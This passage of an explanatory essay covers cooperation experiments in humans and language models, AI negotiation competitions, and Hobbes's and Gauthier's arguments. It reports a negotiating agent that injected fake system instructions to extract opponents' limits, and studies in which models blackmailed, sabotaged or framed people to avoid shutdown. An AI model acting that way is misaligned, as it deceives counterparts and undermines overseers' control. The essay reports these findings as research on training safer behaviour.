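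Resilient cooperators also changed the best strategy for selfish players. In a ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish player whose partner never defects first earns 32 points by defecting only in the last round. Defecting from round eight onward earns 28, because the partner retaliates in the last two rounds. A selfish player therefore does better to wait if enough partners are resilient cooperators. In a learning model estimated by Mao and colleagues, a large enough minority of resilient cooperators could permanently stop cooperation from unravelling.

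The stakes in this experiment were small, so participants gave up little by cooperating. The stakes were much larger on the British game show *Golden Balls*, where two contestants each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both chose to split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) reports that contestants chose to split 53% of the time, with jackpots averaging more than $20,000. They were especially cooperative when the jackpot was small by the show's standards.

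The show differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma in that a contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing, whether they share or steal. Contestants also knew that their friends and several million strangers would be watching. Still, about half chose to share, giving up a chance at thousands of pounds, while the rest tried to take the money from someone they had just promised to share it with.

### Why cooperation decays in groups

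Reciprocity is harder in groups, because a player who stops cooperating to punish one cheat also hurts everyone else. Economists study this with the public goods game. In a typical version, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter adds 60% to the pot and divides it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. But if one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends up with 44 and the others with 24.

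Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other members of their group. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30% were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what others gave. Another 14% gave more as others' contributions rose to a certain level, then gave less as they rose further. The students played only once, so the conditional cooperators gave up money with no chance of gaining from it in later rounds, though they tended to give somewhat less than the average of the other members.

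When people play repeatedly, contributions usually start at around half of the tokens and then fall. One free rider can cause this. Suppose a group has one member who always gives nothing and three conditional cooperators, who each give all 20 tokens in the first round and then match the average that the other three members gave in the previous round. Each cooperator gives about 13.3 tokens in the second round and 8.9 in the third.

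| Round | Contribution of each conditional cooperator |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2.6 |

By round six the group has almost stopped cooperating, although three of its four members would have kept cooperating with one another indefinitely. They can resist the free rider only by giving less, and when one of them does, the others respond by giving less too.

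Removing free riders would not fully stop contributions from falling. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) argue that contributions fall mainly because conditional cooperators give slightly less than others do. Repeated over enough rounds, this small selfish bias does much the same damage as a free rider. If all four members of a group are conditional cooperators but each gives only 90% of what the others gave in the last round, contributions still fall from 20 tokens to under 8 by round ten.

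### Punishment and its limits

People contribute much more if they can punish free riders directly. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players see what each member of their group had contributed and then pay to reduce others' earnings. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, average contributions rose from under a fifth of the tokens to more than half. When groups stayed together for ten rounds, contributions rose further, and in the last round more than 80% of players contributed everything.

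Players paid to punish strangers, mostly those who had contributed little, and did so even in the final round. A purely selfish player would never do this, because punishing costs money and any improvement in the stranger's behaviour benefits somebody else. Selfish free riders who expected everyone to reason this way would ignore the threat of punishment. The threat worked because enough players were willing to lose money by carrying it out.

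Willingness to punish can also do harm. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a public goods game with students in 16 cities around the world. In some places, players often punished people who had contributed more than they had, perhaps as revenge for earlier punishment. In those places, the option to punish increased cooperation little or not at all. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let players punish those who had punished them. Many did, others became reluctant to punish, and contributions fell again.

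Punishment may also cost people more than they gain from it. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues let players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma pay to punish each other. People cooperated more, but their average earnings did not rise, and the players who earned most rarely punished anyone. They responded to defection by defecting, which cost them less than punishing.

The benefits of punishment depend heavily on how long the game lasts. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, extended the public goods game from 10 rounds to 50. In the longer game, groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not, because players seldom had to punish anyone once everyone took the threat seriously. Punishment therefore seems to work best in lasting groups that agree on who deserves it and whose members cannot easily retaliate, but many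 real conflicts don't meet all of these conditions.

### Exploiting artificial partners

Most of these results suggest that a substantial minority of people value cooperation for its own sake. Whether they do might depend on who or what their partner is. The Next Web (2021) reported on experiments by Jurgis Karpus, Bahador Bahrami and colleagues, in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games with partners they believed were either human or artificial. The players expected both to be equally cooperative but exploited the artificial ones more, and Bahrami said that people "are fine with letting the machine down".

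Guilt may explain part of the difference. In a later comparison, participants in the United States felt bad about exploiting a cooperative human but not a cooperative machine, and they cooperated less with machines. Participants in Japan felt much the same about exploiting either, and they cooperated equally with both. If guilt is part of the explanation, the bias against machines depends on culture and could change as people get used to AI systems.

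Merely describing a partner differently can change how people behave. *Experimental Exploration* (2025) found that cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depended on whether the experimenters described the partner as a human, a rule-based program or a language model, but its 30 participants were too few to show much about the size of the effect. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025), a study of 402 people, also describes wider research in which people cooperate less with AI partners and exploit them more.

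How people play also depends on how the machine behaves. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) replaced people's opponents in an open-ended Prisoner's Dilemma with learning algorithms, some of which imitated human players while others maximised their own profit. The theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when they faced the profit-maximising kind. This may be because people play more strategically against a partner that is clearly playing strategically itself. The low cooperation can also change, since people cooperated far more with Anwar and Georgalos's chatbot when they could chat with it first.

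*Exploiting the machine* (2026) found the same asymmetry among 346 students, who cooperated less with artificial agents even though they expected those agents to cooperate. Many were therefore taking advantage of the agents rather than defending themselves against an expected betrayal.

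## Do today's AI models keep cooperating when defection pays?

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026), so it now matters how AI models, as well as people, treat their partners. Researchers study this by giving language models the games that economists give to people. A model reads the rules, the payoffs and any earlier moves as text, then chooses its next move.

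### How much models cooperate

The largest comparison so far, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. The prompts gave the options neutral labels such as J and F, and stated the number of rounds, usually ten. The cooperation rates are averages over ten of the games: four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, three public goods games, and three similar conflicts between individual and group interests, such as sharing a resource that collapses if players take too much.

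Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's larger models. The models differed far less in how well they coordinated with a partner or reasoned several steps ahead.

GPT-5 Nano and Opus 4.6 faced different partners, but this can't explain most of the gap in how often they cooperated. Right after a partner had cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 2.1%. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another and fixed strategies such as Tit for Tat, with five trials of each pairing. Nine stronger models, including Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial of each pairing.

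Cooperation also changed sharply between versions. Cooperation by OpenAI's "Mini" models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, although the larger GPT-5.4 scored 48.4%. Google's "Flash" models rose from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8% over three generations, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso concludes that the company behind a model is the best predictor of how much it cooperates. This fits Anthropic's larger models, which all scored between 69% and 72%, but company is a weak predictor for OpenAI, whose models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, and for Google, whose range was about as wide.

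A business that replaces its negotiating agent with a newer version therefore can't assume the new one will behave like the old one. These results also may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, which researchers have barely tested in such games. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but only to judge how written strategies would treat one another.

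The table shows how often five of Affonso's models cooperated, in percent.

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
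| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Most of the stronger models were conditional cooperators, and Opus 4.6 played much like Tit for Tat. Affonso compares the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger because they almost never cooperated right after a defection. But Tit for Tat also defects right after a defection, so the figures are consistent with either strategy. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B behaved most oddly. It cooperated 14% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22% after its partner defected, which would have given a partner who noticed even more reason to defect.

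### The last round

According to Affonso, people in similar experiments cooperate in about 10% to 20% of last rounds, even though defecting is then safe. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of its 61 games in round nine and none in round ten, the last round. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of its 72 games in round nine and 41 in round ten. One trial per pairing is too few for precise estimates, but this difference is too large to be chance.

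Affonso thinks the Gemini models cooperate strategically, protecting their reputation until it is no longer useful, as players do in the model by Kreps and colleagues. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 seem instead to treat cooperation as valuable in itself, which would be valued cooperation. Their written explanations fit this interpretation, since they mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round.

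The figure of 57% is hard to interpret by itself because it includes games against strategies that always defect. Opus 4.6 probably treated the last round like any other, cooperating with nearly all the partners who had just cooperated and almost none of the others, rather than cooperating about half the time with every partner. For example, if 60% of the partners had cooperated in round nine and the model had responded as it did in the game as a whole, it would have cooperated in about 57% of last rounds.

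The models may have cooperated in round ten because they copied their partner out of habit, even though they could have worked out that defecting earned more. Affonso does not rule out another explanation, that the models don't reason backwards from the end of the game. That would explain why they cooperate in round eight, but it is less plausible for round ten, because a player in the last round doesn't need to reason about future rounds. It only has to notice that there are none and that defecting earns more, and the prompt stated both the round number and the payoffs.

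A later experiment removes the problem of mixed partners. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three models played 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. Some partners followed an extortionate script and others a generous one that always rewarded cooperation. The researchers also told the models whether a partner had a good or bad reputation and showed them pictures of the partner's face after each round.

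Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated with generous partners in the last round of every game, although defecting would have earned it 7 points instead of 5. GPT-5.2 defected in the last round of every game. Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round with partners who had a good reputation. Among partners with a bad reputation, it cooperated more with those whose facial expressions had been friendly.

Yet over whole games, the three models cooperated at nearly the same rate: 57% for Claude, 54% for GPT-5.2 and 52% for Gemini. These averages don't reveal which model would defect when defecting was safe.

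Claude seems to understand the payoffs. In a control game where cooperating earned more whatever the partner did, all three models cooperated every time, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma they mostly defected against extortionate partners. Sonnet 4.6 seems to pass up a small, safe gain from betraying a cooperative partner. But the gain was 2 points that the model could not use for anything, so this is weak evidence of how it would act if defecting were worth a lot to the people it worked for.

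### Contributing when it helps nobody

If a model cooperates because it cares about its partner, it should stop when cooperating does the partner no good. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, there is a known probability that the disaster destroys it all.

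An equal share of the target is 20 units per player. If the risk of catastrophe is below 50%, the group does better on average when nobody contributes. At a risk of 10%, for example, each player keeps 36 units on average if nobody contributes, compared with 20 if everyone contributes an equal share. If there is no risk, contributions are wasted.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models that a company might use to run many agents at once. When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every level of risk above zero, while Grok 4.20 contributed far more. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules were more sensitive to the risk, reaching the target in half of their games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%.

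The games with no risk were the most revealing. The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target. A second prompt replaced this with neutral wording, and a third added to the neutral wording that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows how many of its 40 units each player gave away on average in these games.

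| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models gave away large sums that protected nobody. Neither caution nor concern for the other players can explain this. The models may habitually split a target equally, which looks like cooperation whenever the target is worth reaching.

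This counts against Affonso's reading, but only indirectly, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is smaller than the models that kept cooperating in the last round. Those models did respond to their partners, which a habit of equal splitting doesn't explain but a habit of returning cooperation would. The point at which such a habit amounts to valuing cooperation is partly a philosophical question.

Defecting in the last round can be a habit too. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Its groups reached the target in only 2% of games, but nearly always would have reached it if each player had repeated its previous move. At a 90% risk of loss, a player who has contributed 18 units can contribute 2 more and keep 20 for certain. If the player keeps those 2 units and the group misses the target as a result, the player ends up with 2.2 on average. Qwen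 withheld the last contribution just as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so it seems to have responded to the round number rather than to the payoff.

One such player can make a group miss its target if the group has no margin for error. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 players coped better because they contributed more than they had to. That surplus also encouraged free-riding. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only about half of its usual share when it played with five Grok players.

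### What the prompt says about the goal

Telling Claude Haiku to care only about its own payoff almost eliminated its pointless contributions. But it still did not adjust carefully to the risk, contributing 19.8 units when the risk was 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%. Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave the right answer when asked which plan would earn more on average at each level of risk, but with the original prompt they contributed about the same amount at every level.

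Studies may therefore disagree partly because their prompts state the goal differently. Affonso used no system prompt (where developers usually put standing instructions) and did not test different descriptions of the goal on a large scale. *CoopEval* (2026) told models to maximise their own points, and they almost always defected in single-shot games.

But models given a selfish goal do not always play selfishly. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, told five small open models to maximise their total points over 100 rounds. Three cooperated at least 87% of the time, whether they kept the same partner or changed partners every round. People in a comparable experiment cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones.

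Gao and Raffo's prompt also told the models to act as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, which may have encouraged simple play. The models were much smaller than those in the other studies, and each played only one 100-round game per condition. Still, an instruction to maximise points can make a model defect only if it can infer that defecting earns more.

These results make it risky to describe a model as cooperative without saying what its instructions were. If a prompt lists the payoffs but doesn't state a goal, the model has no particular reason to maximize its points, and it can give some up without going against its instructions. Agents that negotiate for a company are in a different position, because the company will usually want them to earn as much as they can. Experiments that give the model an explicit goal are closer to this case, and in them some models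 largely stopped cooperating.

### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

Reasoning models work through a problem in written steps before they answer. Two papers from 2025 suggested that this makes them less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, GPT-4o played a single-shot public goods game in groups of four. It cooperated in 96% of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when the prompt made it reason through 15 steps first. Most of the drop had happened by five or six steps.

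*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in public goods games where players could join an institution that punished free riders. The ordinary models hardly ever free-rode. The reasoning models free-rode much more often, joined the institution less and earned lower payoffs.

Later results are more mixed. The reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated with generous partners in 91% of rounds. Older models that did not reason before answering did so in 74% of rounds in the same experiment. But the newer models also differed in size and training, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

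Affonso's study allows a closer comparison because it tested two models both with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning made little difference in these games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with it and 39.8% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than its ordinary model, V3.

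The type of game probably explains part of the disagreement. A model that calculates its own payoff more carefully will contribute less in a one-shot public goods game, but it will cooperate until near the end of a repeated game if its partner returns cooperation. GPT-5.2 fits this pattern, since it cooperated with generous partners and then defected in the last round.

The results of *Corrupted by Reasoning* fit less well, because its reasoning models earned less than the ordinary ones. Their free-riding was therefore a poor choice even by selfish standards. Their reasoning may have accounted for the cost of contributing but missed that everyone else would respond to free-riding by contributing less.

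### Which strategies spread?

Companies will tend to keep the agents that earn them the most, so cooperation also has to survive selection. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested this by having four models write complete strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma instead of choosing one move at a time. For each style of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and then turned them into code. The strategies played 1,000-round matches with the usual payoffs. In simulated populations of 12 agents, attitudes that scored well spread until one had taken over. Each simulation ran 500 times.

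When each attitude started with four agents, each would have taken over in a third of the runs by chance alone. With the basic prompt, aggression took over in about 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and in 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies won most often in the other two.

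Zúñiga Bolívar describes this as a cooperative bias, but the prompts told the models which attitude to adopt. The outcome may only mean that the models wrote better cooperative strategies than aggressive ones. When the models criticised and rewrote their own strategies, Claude's aggressive strategies earned about 91% as much as its cooperative ones, up from about 61%, and took over in 23% of runs, up from 2%. The neutral strategies are better evidence of what the models do by default. For three of the models, the neutral strategies written with the basic prompt nearly always cooperated with one another, while GPT-5.4 Mini's did so 88% of the time.

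Mistakes again helped defectors. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggressive agents took over more often for every combination of model and prompt. For Claude with the basic prompt, they took over in 24% of runs, up from 2%. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and moves could still be reversed, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs. They would have taken over in 67% by chance alone, so selection usually did not favour them even then.

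Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a conflicting result by Willis and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of agents with a different kind of selection and found that newer models led to worse outcomes for the group. Nobody has yet established whether the number of agents or the selection process explains the difference.

Population size also mattered in the disaster game. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their mixed groups to simulate what happens when agents copy whichever model earns more. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen, because whoever contributes least in a group always ends up with more than the others. At a risk of 90%, the resulting populations reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model had been chosen at random. In a population of 30 that kept forming new groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at risks of 50% and 90%. There, a model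 that contributed exactly its share could spread because its groups did well, even though it earned less than any free rider in the same group.

### Warm and ruthless negotiators

Real negotiators can talk, make offers and walk away. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments, in which people from dozens of countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent negotiated with every other over simple sales and over contracts with several issues, such as a lease or a job offer. In the first version of the study, every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in performance came from the instructions. The version published in PNAS in 2026 covered more than 180,000 negotiations.

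Agents instructed to be warm (friendly and sympathetic) reached agreement more often than cold agents, and in the contract negotiations they also earned more points for themselves. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones. Warmth therefore helped agents by keeping talks from collapsing, not by getting them better terms.

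One entrant, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Its partners often walked away, so it struggled to earn much. Another agent tricked its opponents into revealing their private limits by sending text that looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation. It claimed more value than any other agent in the first version of the study. But its partners rated it among the worst to deal with, which lowered its overall rank because the organisers also scored agents on their partners' satisfaction. The competition therefore rewarded pleasant behaviour directly, unlike Axelrod's scoring.

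Vaccaro compares the success of warm agents to that of the "nice" strategies in Axelrod's tournaments, but a warm agent can still try to take as much as possible. "Therapist 2.0", one of the strong performers, had instructions to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to "get every drop of value" out of the deal. Its warmth was a means of earning more from its partners, all of whom were free to leave.

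## Is an agent that values cooperation more reliable than one that calculates?

The instructions for "Therapist 2.0" gave it no reason to stay friendly towards a partner who couldn't leave. Philosophers have long asked why anyone should keep an agreement once they would gain by breaking it. Thomas Hobbes posed the best-known version of the question in *Leviathan* (1651), through a character called the Foole.

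### Hobbes's Foole

The Foole appears in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*. He accepts that people make agreements and that others call it unjust to break them. But he argues that each person has to look after their own survival and happiness, so it isn't irrational to break an agreement when doing so benefits them more. One example is an heir who kills his father, the king, to take the throne. The argument is strongest for a prize like this, because the winner may no longer have to fear anyone else's power.

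Hobbes answered the Foole only for cases where the other side has already done its part or some power can compel it to, because he thought promises made without trust or enforcement bound no one. He argued that a lucky outcome doesn't make a reckless act reasonable. He also argued that nobody can survive alone without a government, so everyone needs allies. Someone who openly thinks it reasonable to cheat allies can join a group only if its members misjudge them, and nobody can sensibly stake their life on other people's mistakes. He also thought that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win the throne, and that one who does teaches others to take it the same way.

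Hobbes argues here only that the Foole has miscalculated, not that he should stop calculating. The argument therefore fails if the Foole can hide the breach, or if the breach makes him strong enough to do without allies. The second case is the repeated game in which a player can remove its partner and earn at least as much alone. Hobbes could dismiss this case because he believed no human being was strong or clever enough to be safe alone.

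Hobbes also distinguished between just people and people who merely act justly. He wrote that someone who keeps agreements out of fear is still unjust, because "the apparent benefit" of the act guides their will. A just person who breaks an agreement in a moment of passion, or by mistake, remains just. Hobbes thought few people had the kind of courage that makes someone scorn to live by fraud.

### Gauthier's argument

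In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to give the Foole a better answer, one that doesn't depend on a government or repeated interaction. He asked which disposition it is rational to have, rather than which action is best in the moment. A "straightforward maximizer" always takes the action that benefits it most. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate, even if defecting would earn more, and defects against everyone else.

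In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel describes Gauthier as comparing two arguments about agents whose dispositions everyone can see. According to the first, straightforward maximizers must do better because they never pass up a gain. Gauthier rejected this because it treats other people's behaviour as fixed. If others can see that a straightforward maximizer will exploit them, they won't cooperate, so it never gets the chance. Constrained maximizers pass up the gain from betrayal but receive cooperation that straightforward maximizers do not.

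Computer programs that can read each other's code come close to this kind of transparency, but people do not. Gauthier called people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not perfectly. He then worked out how accurate those judgements have to be.

Suppose exploiting a cooperator earns 1, mutual cooperation earns 2/3, mutual defection earns 1/3 and being exploited earns 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward maximizer wrongly trusts it and is exploited. All other meetings end in mutual defection.

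A constrained maximizer therefore starts from 1/3, gains another 1/3 when it cooperates with its own kind, and loses 1/3 when someone exploits it. On average it earns

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximizer also starts from 1/3, and gains 2/3 whenever it exploits someone, for an average of

1/3 + 2rq/3.

The first is larger when rp > (1 + r)q, or

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, p must be more than three times q for them to do better than straightforward maximizers. For example, if p is 60% and q is 15%, constrained maximizers average 0.41 and straightforward maximizers 0.38. If q rises to 30%, constrained maximizers average 0.38 and straightforward maximizers 0.43.

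The required ratio is 11 when only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, and it falls towards 2 as their share of the population approaches 100%. The first few constrained maximizers are therefore in a difficult position, like Trivers's first reciprocal altruist. The ratio also depends on the payoffs. It is 2.5 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in an evenly split population.

### Pretending, and changing one's mind

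One objection is that all of these benefits come from looking like a constrained maximizer, so the most profitable course would be to look like one and then defect. Gauthier's formula allows for this, since successful pretenders raise q. He replied that for people whom others can partly read, the best way to seem trustworthy may be to be trustworthy, and that constrained maximizers have good reason to get better at reading others. That is true, but straightforward maximizers have equally good reason to get better at pretending, and nothing in the argument guarantees that they will fail.

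A constrained maximizer may not be the most successful honest type. The philosopher Peter Danielson argued in *Artificial Morality* (1992) that a player could do better by cooperating only when its partner's cooperation depends on its own. Such a player is a reliable partner to anyone who would otherwise retaliate, but it exploits anyone who would cooperate regardless.

The more serious objection is that a rational agent should drop the disposition once it has brought its benefit. Suppose the partner has already cooperated, the two will never meet again, and nobody will find out whether the agent defects. Defecting now earns 1 instead of 2/3.

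Gauthier's answer was that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example that suggests otherwise. A robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but the strange things he does under its influence are not. Parfit's point seems right, and by 2013 Gauthier had abandoned constrained maximization as an account of why rational agents cooperate.

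The argument matters less for an agent that values cooperation. Suppose an agent dislikes betraying a partner as much as losing v points. Defecting is then worth only 1 − v to it, so it prefers to cooperate if v is more than 1/3. It then has no reason to reconsider when it gets the chance to defect, because it isn't resisting something it wants. Gauthier showed why being such an agent could be useful, but he did not explain how anyone becomes one.

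### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt and anger commit people to actions they would reject if they only calculated the payoffs. Two people starting a business together may each have chances to steal from it without getting caught. If both would feel too guilty to steal, the business does better than it would with two thieves, so each benefits from having a conscience that the other can recognize. Trivers had explained guilt as a way to repair relationships that were worth continuing. In Frank's account, guilt is useful even when the relationship will not continue, because it makes someone a better partner to choose at the start.

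Anger can work in a similar way. A victim who will spend more on chasing a thief than the stolen goods are worth is acting against their own interest once the theft has happened, but thieves who know this will rob somebody else.

This works only if others can recognize the emotion and it is hard to fake. Frank pointed to signs such as blushing, tone of voice and movements of facial muscles that few people can control at will. He thought the likely result was a lasting mixture of honest people and cheats, because checking a partner's character takes effort. When nearly everyone is honest, few people bother to check, and cheats can return.

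Frank tested this in a 1993 experiment with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Strangers talked in groups of three for up to half an hour, knowing that each would then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma in private with each of the others. They also predicted each other's choices. About 74% of the choices were cooperative. Players expected to cooperate did so about 81% of the time, while players expected to defect did so about 57% of the time, more than twice the overall rate of defection.

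That is clearly better than guessing, but less than Gauthier's argument requires. The figures imply that players trusted roughly 89% of the cooperators and 60% of the defectors, a ratio of about 1.5. Gauthier's condition has the same form if each player judges the other separately, with p as the chance of trusting a cooperator and q as the chance of trusting a defector. With his payoffs and 74% cooperators, p/q would have to exceed 2.3. People who have known each other for years may well reach that ratio, but half an hour with a stranger did not seem to be enough.

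Later results are mixed. Joseph Manson and colleagues reported in 2013 that people could not pick out defectors after small talk with strangers. In 2016, Adam Sparks and colleagues combined several experiments and found that people made better-than-chance predictions when they knew about the game before they talked. This may help because people can then ask about the game and watch how a partner makes a promise.

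### What training gives an AI

An AI model did not evolve a conscience or a tendency to blush, but its developers can train its dispositions directly. Training is therefore another way an agent could come to value cooperation. But the disposition also has to hold in situations the training didn't cover.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) put models in fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. These tests are closer to the Foole's case than a ten-round game for points is, because a model facing shutdown has no future relationship to protect. However, they don't test cooperation between equals.

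Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Training helped much more when the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, reducing the rate to about 3%.

Training that looked quite different from the tests worked even better. In the "difficult advice" examples, the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so it has no temptation to resist. Training on these examples did as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples, with 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly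 better than with no extra training.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories involved blackmail. Such improvements lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

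Some results also suggested that a trained disposition can be narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one dilemma when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. A company that sells a negotiating agent under its own brand name might therefore get less of the trained character than it expects.

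Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a more pessimistic assessment from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, but it suggests that developers still can't count on getting the better results.

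A model's behavior in one economic game may not predict its behavior even in another economic game. Affonso found that models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma also tended to trust more, but did not demand less when bargaining with other models. This is not necessarily a fault, since an honest trader can still bargain hard. But it makes a high cooperation rate poor evidence of how generous a model will be when two sides divide a gain.

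A disposition also has to last through later training. The reinforcement learning in *Teaching Claude Why* rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the disposition. In August 2026, Anthropic reported early success with AI agents that design alignment training for other models, but it did not test whether the improvements persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An agent trained for months to win negotiations would be a harder case, because training would reward every profitable betrayal its developers failed to notice.

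### Why small temptations reveal little

Valuing cooperation adds one term to the condition for a single large betrayal. If an agent counts the betrayal itself as a loss of v, it defects only when the gain, G, satisfies

G > v + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, a strategic agent (v = 0) defects when the gain from defecting is above 18, and an agent with v = 5 defects when it is above 23. An observer can tell them apart only when the gain is between 18 and 23.

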